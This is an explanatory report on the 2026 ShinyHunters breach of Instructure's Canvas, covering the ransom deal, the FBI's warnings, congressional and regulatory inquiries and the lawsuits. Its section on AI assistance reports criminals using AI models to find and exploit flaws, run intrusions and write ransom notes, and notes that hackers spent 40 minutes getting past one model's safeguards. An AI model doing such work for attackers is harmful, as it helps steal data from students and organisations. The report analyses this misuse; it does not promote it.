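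Instructure also had its own reasons to pay, since a leak would have embarrassed it and strengthened the lawsuits against it. Its concern for students may still have been sincere, but the people who judged the payment worthwhile stood to benefit from it.

The FBI advises victims not to pay. It has long warned that payment doesn't guarantee that hackers will destroy the data or refrain from asking for more, as IDM notes. It also objects that ransoms make the crime profitable. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance made the second argument about this case in Tech Times' *Instructure Pays ShinyHunters Ransom to Protect 275 Million Canvas Users' Private Data* (2026), saying that the payment risked making ransoms a normal response to attacks.

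The second argument is harder to answer. Instructure and its customers suffer if the deal fails, but if it succeeds, they benefit while much of the harm falls on the next company that ShinyHunters attacks with the proceeds. Each victim can therefore have a sensible reason to pay, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. It is hard to say how much difference one payment makes to a group that was already running several campaigns at once, but a successful attack on a company that serves thousands of schools encourages attacks on similar companies.

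Michael Klein, of the Institute for Security and Technology, told Cybersecurity Dive that he generally agrees with the FBI but would find a payment acceptable if stolen data or a disabled system could lead to physical harm, as in an attack on a hospital. He didn't think the Canvas data posed that risk.

Klein's test is sensible, but nobody could have applied it properly on 12 May. The public then knew that the hackers had messages but knew almost nothing about what was in them. The University of Melbourne's later offer of help to people with urgent safety concerns suggests that a few messages might have met the test, but Instructure couldn't have identified them before the deadline.

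Klein's other objection, that criminals may go on to extort the schools anyway, applies even if the messages were dangerous. Instructure could reasonably expect to buy only a lower chance of publication on 12 May and an end to the open threats against schools. It seems to have got both. That is worth something, particularly to children whose messages anyone could otherwise have searched, but much less than the deletion described in the announcement. Minder, the negotiator, thought one could argue it either way, and it is hard to be more definite without knowing the price.

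### The FBI's notice of 15 May

Four days after the agreement, the FBI published a warning for students and staff. It referred to an attack on "an online Learning Management System" without naming Canvas or Instructure, and didn't mention the agreement.

The FBI's notice *ShinyHunters* (2026) mostly describes how the group pressures its victims. Its members send threatening texts, phone victims' relatives, and sometimes resort to swatting (making a false emergency call so that armed police go to someone's home). They may also claim to have embarrassing photos or videos, which often don't exist.

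The FBI advised anyone contacted by a supposed hacker not to pay or reply, to check unexpected requests through another channel, and to wait for their school to explain what the hackers had taken. The bureau had said much the same during the attack. This advice was for individuals and is separate from the FBI's advice to companies about ransoms, so the notice wasn't an open criticism of Instructure.

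The FBI warned that ShinyHunters could sell stolen data to other criminals, or use data from education platforms to impersonate teachers, IT support or financial aid offices. This fits badly with the idea that the data was gone. In *FBI warns students and staff that ShinyHunters may come knocking*, the security writer Cluley (2026) read the warning as a polite reminder that the data might still be out there, and advised students to assume it was.

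That is good advice, but the notice isn't evidence that the FBI knew of a surviving copy. It describes what the hackers could do, and much of it covers their usual methods. The warning would have been sensible even if ShinyHunters had deleted everything. Millions of people had heard that hackers had their messages, so anybody could frighten them with an email signed "ShinyHunters". An FBI spokesperson had already told The Record that such a message doesn't necessarily mean the sender has the recipient's data.

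### Whether the data has surfaced since

Nearly seven months after the agreement, no public leak is known beyond the samples the hackers posted in early May. No school has reported a new ransom demand using Canvas files, whereas North Carolina reported one using the PowerSchool data. The second wave of PowerSchool demands came a little over four months after the first demand, so the Canvas agreement has already lasted longer.

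The silence makes it more likely that ShinyHunters at least decided not to publish the data. It is much weaker evidence that the group deleted it, because a copy could remain on a forgotten drive without anyone outside the group knowing. School data also keeps its value for a long time, and a 12-year-old's message about a family crisis could still hurt them when they are 20.

Police may eventually be better able than Instructure to determine whether the hackers kept the agreement. They got into LockBit's systems and learned what it had kept, and they have since arrested several suspected members of ShinyHunters. Canvas files dated after 11 May on the suspects' computers could show that the hackers broke the agreement. Finding none would be encouraging, but the hackers could still have copies on devices the police don't have.

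## Was the attack AI-assisted?

An attack counts as AI-assisted if people used an AI model for some step of it, such as finding a flaw, writing code or deceiving staff. By spring 2026, criminals commonly used AI this way in other attacks, and it could have helped with nearly every step of the Canvas attack. When the claim that ShinyHunters had used it against Canvas began to circulate in May, nobody had published any evidence for it. Better evidence came in September, when Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report describes a theft that closely resembles this one but doesn't name the victim.

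### The claims of May 2026

*Cyberattack disrupts thousands of US schools* (Chivers, 2026), a short newsletter item from the news site Semafor, described the attack as "likely AI-assisted" and called it "a harbinger of cybersecurity's chaotic future". Chivers gave no source or evidence for either statement. Semafor published the item at 6:45 am Eastern Time on 8 May, a little over 14 hours after Instructure shut Canvas down.

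Hardly anyone outside the investigation could have had evidence that morning. Instructure had published little more than brief status notices, and its account of the support ticket came ten days later. Chivers also wrongly wrote that the hackers wanted crypto payments to unlock the system, so the item was probably written quickly from early reports.

The word "likely" might have been a guess based on general trends. If many criminals use AI, a given group probably used it for something. That reasoning is fair, but it applies equally to almost any cyberattack in 2026 and provides no specific information about this one. Under such a broad definition, an attack would count as AI-assisted even if a hacker had only asked a chatbot to fix one line of a script.

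A few days later, a Chicago television station went further. *Fallout from the ransomware attack on Canvas used by thousands of universities* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) reported that a former White House official, Jake Braun, "says artificial intelligence was used in this attack". Braun is a former deputy national cyber director who heads the Cyber Policy Initiative at the University of Chicago.

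The statement appears in the subheading and the opening paragraph. The headline doesn't mention AI, and neither of Braun's two quoted remarks about AI is specifically about Canvas. He described AI as "almost, like, commoditizing hacking" and worried about "how AI is making this so much easier for bad guys". Braun may have said something more specific that the reporters didn't quote, or they may have turned a general remark into a claim about this attack. Their opening paragraph also attributes to Braun the common but mistaken claim that Instructure paid to get its system back.

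Nothing in the story suggests that Braun had seen evidence from the investigation. He spoke partly as a worried teacher, and told Rivera and colleagues that he hadn't opened any emails since the attack because he couldn't tell which were real.

The people who had seen the evidence didn't mention AI. The *On EdTech* account of the May webinar by Instructure and CrowdStrike doesn't mention it, and neither the hackers nor any prosecutor appears to have said publicly that AI played a part in the Canvas attack. This silence is weak evidence either way, because Instructure was explaining how the hackers got in and what it had fixed, which it could do without knowing whether AI had written their code.

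### Finding the flaws

The hackers exploited two stored cross-site scripting flaws, the first through a support ticket and the second in the discussion feature. Someone with the source code can look for such flaws by tracing user input from the form where it is entered to the page where it is displayed, and checking whether any path skips the step that removes harmful code. An AI model can do this quickly across a large program. Instructure publishes the core code of Canvas, including discussions, but that code may not include the support tool.

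The hackers could also have worked without Canvas's source code, by typing harmless test code into every input field and watching whether it ran. A Free-For-Teacher account gave them a live copy of Canvas to practise on. They couldn't see a support employee's screen, but they could have written the test code to send them a message when it ran there.

People have found such flaws by hand for more than twenty years, and ordinary scanning programs look for them too. By 2026 some criminals were using AI to find them. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose AI agents tested live websites for cross-site scripting and other weaknesses without human supervision, and exploited what they found. That criminal had no reported connection with Canvas.

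A skilled person could have carried out the second attack this quickly without AI. The hackers got back in through a different flaw a week after losing their access, which is long enough for someone who already knows that Canvas cleans some input badly to find another flaw. They may also have found both flaws before April and kept one in reserve.

A flaw doesn't show how someone found it. The most useful evidence would be the hidden code in the ticket and Canvas's logs. The code might have comments or a layout typical of AI-written code, and the logs might show a burst of test submissions from free accounts. Instructure has published neither. Even with the logs, it would be hard to tell an AI agent from an ordinary scanner.

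### Google's evidence of an AI-made exploit

Three days after Semafor's item, Google published a case in which investigators did have the hackers' code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that prominent cybercriminals, whom Google didn't name, had been planning to attack many victims at once using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker has had no chance to fix. Their exploit was the first for a zero-day that Google believed was developed with AI. Google warned the software's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

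The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a web browser. It let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check. The programmer had assumed that certain requests could be trusted and written a fixed exception for them into the code, which contradicted the rule that everyone must pass the second check.

Google had the Python script that exploited the flaw and pointed to several signs of AI assistance in it. The script was full of docstrings, notes explaining what each part of a program does, written as if for a beginner. It had detailed help menus and a neat, textbook-style block of code for colouring text on the screen. It also contained an invented score on CVSS, the standard scale for how severe a flaw is. Criminals have little reason to rate a flaw they are keeping secret, but a model trained on thousands of security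 advisories might add a score because advisories usually include one.

Google concluded with "high confidence" from the structure and content of the code that the criminals had used a model both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The published evidence is stronger for the exploitation than for the discovery, since a person could have found the exception by reading the code and then asked a model to write the script. To support its conclusion about the discovery, Google also argued that language models are better than conventional tools at noticing this kind of flaw. Conventional tools look for crashes and dangerous paths through the code, so they tend to miss code that runs perfectly but contradicts what its author intended.

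This argument would count slightly against AI involvement in the Canvas case. Google contrasted the flaw it described with common mistakes such as "improper input sanitization", a failure to clean what users submit. Both Canvas flaws were of that common kind, which conventional tools are designed to catch.

Signs of AI use are also easy to remove from code. Hackers can delete the comments or ask the model not to write any. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, told The CyberWire that for every zero-day Google can trace to AI, there are probably many more. If Instructure published the code from the support ticket and it looked like it was written by a person, that would only slightly reduce the chance that a model had helped.

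### Deceiving staff and writing the note

The April intrusion involved very little deception, because opening support tickets was the employee's job. A model could have written a convincing request from a confused teacher, but so could almost anyone. Instructure hasn't published the ticket, and a few sentences probably wouldn't show whether a person or a model wrote them.

ShinyHunters has reportedly used AI to deceive people over the phone. Büyükkaya (2025) wrote in *ShinyHunters Calling*, an analysis for the security firm EclecticIQ, that members of the group had abused Vapi and Bland, two commercial services that make automated phone calls with a synthetic voice. With Bland, the caller scripts a conversation with branching paths. A language model then selects each reply based on the victim's answers and can improvise when the victim departs from the script. The caller can also choose the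 voice's gender and regional accent.

Büyükkaya was confident about this, but the published evidence is thin. The illustrations show how Bland works, and the one sample call comes from a simpler service that asks customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to press 1. The article doesn't link an AI caller to any particular breach. It also reports that the group's leader, known as ShinyCorp, was recruiting people who had proved they could deceive others by phone, which would be less necessary if software were making most of the calls.

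Another security firm, Silent Push, described a campaign by the group against more than 100 organisations as "human-led", with a real person calling employees or help desks, according to Hackread's *ShinyHunters Target 100+ Firms Using Phone Calls to Bypass SSO Security*. Both firms could be right if they were describing different members or different months. The disagreement hardly matters for Canvas, because Instructure's account of the two intrusions doesn't include a phone call.

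Criminals had used AI to write ransom notes before 2026. Anthropic (2025) reported that one criminal had used Claude Code, its tool for writing and running programs, in a series of thefts. According to a summary in Particle News' *Anthropic details AI driven extortion spree as it tightens safeguards*, this person extorted at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. Claude read the victims' stolen financial records, suggested how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each victim. The demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000.

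The Canvas note needed none of that work. The hackers showed one short message at roughly 300 schools, and its only tailored detail was a line mocking Instructure's "security patches". A group that had been extorting companies for years could have adapted an old note in a few minutes. Nobody has reported any sign that a model polished the wording, and it would have made no difference to the attack if one had.

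### Copying the data

AI could have saved the hackers the most time once they were inside Canvas. They had an employee's access to a large system they hadn't built. To copy data from thousands of schools, they had to learn which API requests return users and messages, and find a way to keep their access. They then needed a program that went through the schools one by one and recovered from failed requests.

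A good programmer could write the attack program in a few days using the public documentation. The hackers had about three days, from 25 to 28 April, so they wouldn't have needed AI to write it in time. Canvas's logs wouldn't show whether they used AI, because the logs record only the requests the server received, and those would be the same whoever wrote the program.

Better evidence would come from the hackers' own computers or from the company whose model they used. Such evidence can be detailed, as it was for a series of thefts from nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports the security firm Gambit Security's finding that those hackers typed more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands. Claude produced and ran about 75% of the remote hacking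 activity, although it refused some requests and the hackers needed 40 minutes to get around its safeguards. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to make sense of the stolen data.

Nobody has published anything comparable that names Canvas, but Anthropic's September report comes close. It describes several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who used Claude, including one hacker who attacked an unnamed company that, like Instructure, sells its software as a hosted service.

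| | Anthropic's unnamed case | The Canvas attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliate | Hackers using the ShinyHunters name |
| Way in | Cross-site scripting | Stored cross-site scripting, through a support ticket |
| Wider access | Created and converted privileged tokens | Used an employee's session and obtained an authorisation token |
| Copying | APIs, bulk exports and collection across many customers | Canvas's APIs, plus its export tools by the hackers' account |
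| Victims | Thousands of customer organisations | Thousands of schools, by the hackers' account |
| Date | Disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | April 2026 |

The unnamed company is probably Instructure. It is unusual for a theft to both begin with cross-site scripting and reach thousands of a single vendor's customers. In 2026, ShinyHunters usually got in by other means, such as phone calls, badly configured Salesforce sites and a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft software.

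It could still be another company. Braun said that many victims during his time at the White House paid and never reported the attack. But a vendor would find it hard to keep quiet about a theft from thousands of its customers, since many of them would have to warn their own users. Anthropic also says that a breach of "an enterprise software company" took only hours from first access to bulk theft. That might not fit Canvas, where it took about three days, but it's unclear whether Anthropic is referring to the same breach.

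Instructure may well know the answer, because Anthropic says it worked with victims after banning the accounts. The link remains an inference until one of the companies confirms it, though a much stronger one than was possible in May.

If the company is Instructure, then according to the report, Claude helped the hacker find and understand its APIs, create tokens, and build tools for exporting data in bulk. The report doesn't say that Claude found the cross-site scripting flaw. The hacker collected reports that security researchers had submitted to companies' bug bounty programmes, which pay people for finding flaws, and used them to prepare attacks on particular targets. So a person may have found the flaw, perhaps with help from other people's research, and used AI to get the data out faster. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much longer this theft would have taken without Claude.

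Semafor would then have been right that the attack was AI-assisted, at least in April, but the evidence would have come four months after its claim. There is still no evidence connecting AI with the defacement of 7 May.

### The group's other campaigns

The affiliates in Anthropic's report relied on AI much more heavily in some other thefts. One breached a software provider and used that access to copy data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operation took more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, a hacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

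A French-speaking hacker known as "frkoo" automated an earlier stage with programs that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Several affiliates also stole their victims' keys for AI services, and one used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations at the owner's expense.

Anthropic made these findings about its own product, and outsiders can't check them against the original conversations. The company has some interest in appearing vigilant, but it gains little from disclosing that criminals used Claude to rob its customers. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) writes that security experts largely praised the report and notes that the report gives no overall figures on misuse.

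A weaker claim concerns the group's attacks on Salesforce customers. In a June 2026 article for The Hacker News, *Hacking Salesforce Sites With an LLM Agent*, the security company Reco suggested that ShinyHunters had "possibly used an LLM", or large language model, to write its scanning tools. Reco gave no evidence, and went on to present its own AI agent for testing Salesforce sites.

The more ordinary explanation, which doesn't involve AI, is fairly complete. In January 2026, Mandiant released AuraInspector, a free tool that helps companies find mistakes in the setup of their public Salesforce websites. The hackers then modified it to extract data as well, and scanned large numbers of sites, according to Salesforce's advisory in ITPro's *Salesforce issues customer alert as ShinyHunters group claims Experience Cloud breach*. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters claims new campaign targeting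 Salesforce Experience Cloud sites* reported that the group said it had been breaking into such sites since September 2025, four months before the tool's release. Programmers often use AI to modify public programs, so Reco's guess is plausible but unproven.

Evidence about one campaign also may not apply to another, because several clusters of hackers share the ShinyHunters name, as Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters* confirmed in October. If frkoo relied on AI every day, that is weak evidence about the people who attacked Canvas, who may never have worked with frkoo. The unnamed theft in September's report is more relevant because it resembles the Canvas attack.

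The number of criminals using AI by then is hard to estimate. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a move towards "industrial-scale" use, and said that attackers most often used models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, quoted Anthropic's finding that AI had directly carried out or orchestrated "a majority of the operations". That finding covers only notable cases that Anthropic selected, all involving Claude, so it doesn't show that AI ran most cyberattacks. The two reports show that AI use was common among quite different kinds of attackers, including students and spies.

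### Mythos and the forecast

Semafor's wider argument was about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected companies, organisations and governments because of its skill at finding security flaws. Chivers wrote that Mythos had found hundreds of unknown flaws in browsers and websites, and that Mozilla had confirmed almost all of those in Firefox. Chivers argued that Chinese open models with similar abilities would arrive soon, and that hackers would then find any unfixed flaw.

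Some programmers doubted that Mythos was so special. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received a Mythos report that listed five flaws in curl as confirmed. His team decided that only one was a real flaw they hadn't known about, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Found Evidence of Hackers Using AI*. Stenberg called the excitement mostly a "successful marketing stunt". His account was fair, but it covered only one program in May, and Mozilla's experience with Firefox had been very different.

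Mythos had little to do with the Canvas attack. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, another of its most capable models, in any of the cases it investigated up to August. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Chivers presented the attack as an early sign of a danger, but that danger depended on models the hackers didn't have.

Chinese companies were trying to catch up. Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba alone, The Straits Times reported. But only one of the distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Copying Claude doesn't prove that anyone can now download a Chinese model as good as Mythos at finding flaws, so this part of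 the forecast remains hard to judge.

The other part came true without such a model. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, who set Claude to search for flaws in network equipment around the clock. Claude read the equipment's software, guessed where a flaw might be, wrote code to exploit it, tested the code on a copy and tried again. In one month this produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. In November, IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) reported that an AI system had built and run an attack in under six hours, stealing thousands of logins.

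Chivers' claim that hackers will find every remaining hole is still too strong. A dozen possible flaws in a month is a lot for a small team but far from all of them, and defenders have AI tools too. Google's AI agent Big Sleep has already found a flaw that criminals were about to exploit, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group.

Canvas would be a good candidate for the same treatment. On EdTech argued that Instructure probably skipped the search for similar flaws after the first intrusion. A model can do much of that search in hours, and hackers can run it too because the core code of Canvas is public.

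## What lawmakers, regulators and courts did

A House committee, a Senate committee and the Department of Education each sent Instructure questions on 11 and 12 May, as it was announcing its agreement with the hackers. All three set deadlines before the end of the month. None of the answers appears to be public. Canvas users had started suing on 5 May. By late 2026 a federal court in Utah had combined dozens of their cases, but it doesn't appear to have ruled on whether Instructure owes anyone money.

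### The letters from Congress

Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, wrote to Steve Daly a few hours before Instructure announced the deal. He asked Daly "or a senior representative" to brief the committee by 21 May, and to confirm by 14 May that someone would come. He wanted to hear about both intrusions, the stolen data and Instructure's notices to schools. He also asked whether the company had worked properly with federal law enforcement and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which the committee oversees. Garbarino said the hackers' figures might be wrong, but that the gap between those figures and Instructure's public account called for "a full and transparent accounting".

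Some of the press, including Fadilpašić in *US Congress calls Instructure CEO as it investigates Canvas breach*, reported that the committee had called Daly in to testify. Garbarino had asked for a briefing, and would have accepted someone other than Daly. A briefing is usually a private meeting with members or their staff, whereas a witness at a hearing normally speaks in public and on the record. The committee doesn't appear to have held a hearing on the attack, and there is no public record of Daly testifying. A private briefing may have taken place unannounced. Instructure didn't respond when The Record asked about the letter.

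The next day, Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate HELP Committee, and Tommy Tuberville, who chairs its education subcommittee, sent Daly eight written questions with a deadline of 28 May. They asked when Instructure first knew of the attack, which federal agencies it had told and when, and how it was reaching the parents of children under 18. They also asked what it had fixed after the Salesforce breach of September 2025.

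In their last question, the senators asked for the "specific terms" of the agreement with the hackers and a description of the data it covered, and asked whether the hackers had taken anything else. A full answer would reveal whether Instructure paid and how much. Neither the company nor the committee seems to have published one.

In *Congressional Letter Canvas Cyber Attack* (2026), members of the House urged the Justice Department to prosecute the hackers and the Education Department to give schools more cybersecurity training and technical help. After a hacker breached PowerSchool in December 2024, Michael Klein, then the Education Department's senior cybersecurity adviser, brought together 41 states and Guam within a few days to share information, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Canvas owner reaches ‘agreement’ with threat actors after data breach*. There is no public sign of a similar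 federal meeting over Canvas.

### What the Education Department asked for

Colleges already had to report security incidents to the department. Its Federal Student Aid office now asked them to immediately report any ransom message or sign of unauthorised access through Canvas, and said it was tracking every school that had received a notice from Instructure or seen suspicious activity. This tracking would give the department a count of affected American schools that didn't depend on the hackers' list, but it doesn't appear to have published one.

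The office advised colleges to check their logs for 25 April to 8 May, close free accounts that teachers had opened outside the college's control, and make sure suppliers couldn't reach student data they didn't need. It also urged multi-factor authentication for everyone and said the attack showed the danger of accounts without it. This is good general advice, though it would not have prevented the April theft.

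On 29 May the office updated its alert with a link to a letter that another part of the department had sent to Instructure on 12 May. The U.S. Department of Education (2026) wrote in the letter that hackers had gained access to student records and that "violations of FERPA likely occurred". FERPA, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, is the main federal law on the privacy of student records.

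Frank Miller, who heads the department's Student Privacy Policy Office, asked Instructure to report by 25 May how many American school pupils and college students were affected, counted separately, and what kinds of data were involved. He also requested many internal documents, including risk assessments, staff training records, network diagrams, the results of simulated attacks and the company's rules on using AI. The most relevant were probably the logs of the company's reviews of who had access to sensitive systems, since one support employee's login had apparently given access to the records of thousands of schools.

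Miller added that the department was concerned by its "understanding" that Instructure had agreed to pay a ransom. This isn't strong evidence of a payment, because the only conversation with the company that Miller mentioned took place the week before, when no agreement had been announced. The department may therefore have been relying on news reports.

### How far FERPA reaches a supplier

FERPA gives students, or their parents while they are children, the right to see the student's education records, to ask for corrections and, with exceptions, to decide who else may see them. It applies to schools that receive money from Education Department programmes (McDaniels, Stewart and Shellgren, 2018, *Putting Policy into Practice*). Nearly all American state schools and most universities receive this money, but schools abroad generally don't, and neither do many private schools for children.

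Instructure holds student records under an exception that lets a school share them without consent when it hires a company to do a job its own staff would otherwise do. The school must keep direct control over how the company uses the records, and the company may not pass them on for other purposes. The law therefore treats Instructure somewhat like a member of the school's staff, and the school remains responsible to the government for what happens to the records.

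Miller's statement referred to likely violations but didn't say who had committed them. FERPA's main rule forbids federal funding for schools with a "policy or practice" of releasing records improperly, and it isn't clear that a school has one when data is stolen from its supplier. The statement was an early opinion, and the department doesn't appear to have followed it with a formal finding against Instructure or any school.

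The available penalties don't suit the case either. The department can withhold a school's federal money, which would punish the victims. If a supplier improperly passes records on, the department can bar the affected school from giving that supplier records for at least five years. If the department applied that ban widely to Instructure, thousands of schools would have to replace Canvas at once, which would cause far more disruption than the attack did.

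A student who thinks a school has violated FERPA can complain to the US Department of Education, according to the San Mateo County Community College District's *FERPA, Student Privacy and Compliance*. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that individuals can't sue to enforce its limits on disclosure, so the people suing Instructure have to rely on other law.

### Other regulators

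CISA issued an alert about the attack, according to the National Law Review, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned about fake Canvas messages. Both advised potential victims. The FTC can also take action against companies with poor security. No state attorney general appears to have announced a case over Canvas.

It may be too early to expect a settlement over Canvas. A breach at Illuminate Education, which also kept records for schools, began in late 2021 and exposed academic and health information on millions of students. Illuminate did not agree to the security programme the FTC required until 2025. It also agreed to pay $5.1 million to settle with three states, according to *Canvas Gets Schooled*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. If officials took as long over Canvas, the first settlement would come in about 2030.

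Outside the United States, the most detailed official findings so far probably come from Hong Kong, where the privacy commissioner's investigation produced the revised count of affected people in August. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation gives regulators a more direct way to act against Instructure than FERPA does. A supplier that handles data for a school has its own duty to keep the data secure and to tell the school about a breach "without undue delay", and a regulator can fine it. Instructure noticed the intruders on 29 April, then announced the incident publicly, and notified the affected schools individually on 5 or 6 May. A European regulator could still ask why the individual notices took about a week.

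### Who sued, and why

Jabon Peterman filed the first suit on 5 May in the federal court in Utah, Instructure's home state, two days before the ransom note appeared. Peterman accuses the company of negligence and of breaking an implied contract, an unwritten promise to protect their data that users could reasonably assume. According to K-12 Dive, the suit lists identity theft, the cost of guarding against it, loss of privacy, anxiety and emotional distress as harms that users have suffered or will suffer.

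The ransom note led to many more lawsuits. The list attached to *General Order 26-007* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, includes eight filed on 8 May alone. Most were proposed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The same day, Aaron Hinds, a University of Denver graduate, sued Instructure in New York, along with KKR, the investment firm that helped buy it in 2024. Hinds claims that KKR was negligent too, according to Bloomberg Law's *KKR, Instructure Sued After Canvas EdTech Tool Data Breach* (2026). KKR declined to comment.

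A nursing student at Baylor University sued in Waco, Texas, under the name Jane Doe. Her case was one of more than two dozen in federal courts by then, according to Government Technology's *Lawsuits Follow Disruptions from Cyber Attack on Canvas*. In San Diego, a resident argued that someone had probably already misused some of his stolen data, according to 10News' *Lawsuit filed in San Diego vs. Canvas developer following cyberattack*. He asked for damages, better security and proof that class members' data had been deleted, though Instructure could prove this only for its own copies.

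On 22 May, Moore Public Schools in Oklahoma also sued. It was the only school district among the plaintiffs on the Utah court's list. Schools have different losses from students, such as staff time and the cost of notifying families, and they have actual contracts to sue over.

On 27 May the Utah court's chief judge, Jill Parrish, paused every related case there except Peterman's to avoid duplicate work and conflicting decisions. At the time, 30 other cases were listed. In June a judge merged 33 actions, which now continue as *In re: Instructure Data Breach Litigation*, because they made similar claims for overlapping groups of people, according to *Utah Federal Judge Consolidates 33 Education Data Breach Complaints* (Mealey's, 2026).

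On 24 August, in the latest publicly reported step, the court chose lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. It has divided the litigation into three provisional tracks, including one for individual users, according to Chimicles Schwartz Kriner & Donaldson-Smith's *CSKD Partner Beena McDonald Appointed to Plaintiffs’ Executive Committee* (2026). Another is probably for schools, since the PowerSchool litigation has a separate track for districts.

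The PowerSchool case also gives a rough idea of the timetable. The court there appointed lawyers for the school districts in May 2025 and, eight months later, heard arguments over whether to dismiss the case. At the same pace, the Utah court would hear such arguments in about April 2027, and a trial or settlement could come much later.

### Whether the lawsuits can succeed

Amelia Vance, who heads the Public Interest Privacy Center, told K-12 Dive that American law gives people little protection when someone violates their data privacy. She said most of these suits won't succeed without a contract that has "some bite".

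The lawsuits against PowerSchool suggest that they can at least get past a motion to dismiss. By May 2026 PowerSchool and its owner, Bain Capital, had largely failed to persuade a judge to dismiss individual victims' claims, Bloomberg Law reported. The court also let school districts' contract claims go ahead, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, a law firm that represents plaintiffs in the case. The contract ruling is encouraging for Moore Public Schools. Bain's largely unsuccessful attempt to have the claims dismissed is some help to Hinds, who has to show that an investor can be responsible for the security of a company it owns.

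But the PowerSchool data included Social Security numbers and medical records. Plaintiffs in federal court have to show a concrete injury, and a serious risk of identity theft is easier to show when the stolen data includes a Social Security number than when it is only a name and a university email address. There is also no confirmed misuse of the Canvas data. The strongest individual claims may therefore come from people whose private messages the hackers copied. A student who wrote to a teacher about an illness lost some privacy when a stranger took the message, even if no one tried to steal money afterwards.

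Those students need to know that the hackers have their messages, but in the summer Instructure was still working out for schools whose messages were stolen. A federal judge in California threw out an earlier proposed class action over Instructure's use of student data, calling it an "ambitious pleading" without specific facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Instructure Defeats Unspecific Privacy Suit Over Student Data*. The new plaintiffs can point to a theft that the company admits. If their case isn't dismissed, they may be able to obtain the forensic evidence that Instructure hasn't published.

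### The end of Free-For-Teacher

The clearest change was to Free-For-Teacher, the free accounts the hackers had twice used to get in. Instructure suspended the accounts in May, then reopened them for a final 24 hours, starting late on 27 July, so that teachers could export their materials. A teacher on holiday could easily have missed it. UW–Madison posted its notice only a week before.

Instructure no longer registers new Free-For-Teacher accounts. In September it introduced Canvas Lite, a free replacement for independent educators, who can build a course, invite students and start teaching "right away", according to Instructure's *Say Hello to Canvas Lite*. If Canvas Lite follows the plan that Steve Proud described in May, it lacks the support function that the hackers used in April. It presumably still has discussions, which the hackers used in May, so its safety also depends on how well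 Canvas sanitizes what users write.

Daly also announced in late May that Instructure was forming an advisory board on security and resilience. The board could be useful if it can see the company's test results and publish criticism, but advisory boards normally can't force a company to act.

### Why schools stayed

No school or university appears to have announced that it left Canvas because of the attack, although some may have decided to leave when their contracts end. Brown University turned on a redesigned grading tool in all its Canvas courses for the summer term and gave teachers until 19 December to stop using the old version. For the autumn term, the University of Alberta was helping instructors who were new to teaching with Canvas. It also had to remind users that emails from Instructure's outside address were genuine, which shows how hard it is for students to recognize fake ones.

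Virginia is an example of why it is difficult for schools to leave Canvas. In 2021 the state agreed to pay nearly $4 million a year to license the platform for 1.4 million users, according to Dickens (2026), in *Canvas is back in the classroom despite security concerns following hack*. The state pays less than $3 per user, and local school divisions get Canvas free. A division that left would have to pay for another system, move its courses and retrain its teachers. Lawmakers were discussing whether to charge divisions part of the cost, which might lead some to consider alternatives, as much for money as for security.

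A rival system could have similar flaws, and a school that switched would still depend on one supplier. Moving to paper would address both problems more completely, and it has some political support. By late May at least nine laws in eight states limited screen time or technology in schools, according to Vance. Klein thought the Canvas attack might become a turning point in the debate over school technology because many schools can't function without their learning management system. The laws are part of a wider debate about children and screens, and there is no good evidence that the attack caused any of them.

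Changes to contracts are even harder to find, because schools rarely announce them. Contract terms largely determine who pays for a breach, and Reed Smith advised institutions to check what their agreements with Instructure say about security, breach notification and limits on Instructure's liability, and whether Instructure would have to cover claims against the institutions.

### Who should bear the cost

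Reed Smith makes the best case for putting the cost on Instructure. Schools had no part in the security decisions that let the hackers in, couldn't independently audit the company's systems and couldn't prevent the intrusion. Only Instructure could have fixed the support tool or limited what one employee's login could reach. If schools pay for failures they can't prevent, Instructure has less reason to spend money on preventing them.

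The opposing argument is that schools knowingly put their courses, messages and exams on one company's system because it was cheap and convenient. Some could have asked harder questions first. The Utah Privacy Commission's *Educational Data Collection & Breaches* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of Utah's school districts by the state auditor, in which 70% said they didn't audit their technology suppliers or weren't sure whether they did. Another 15% relied on a supplier's written assurance. Only 30% had a written process for deleting data, and old accounts probably added greatly to the number of people whose data was stolen. The commission estimated that the attack affected nearly a million students in Utah alone.

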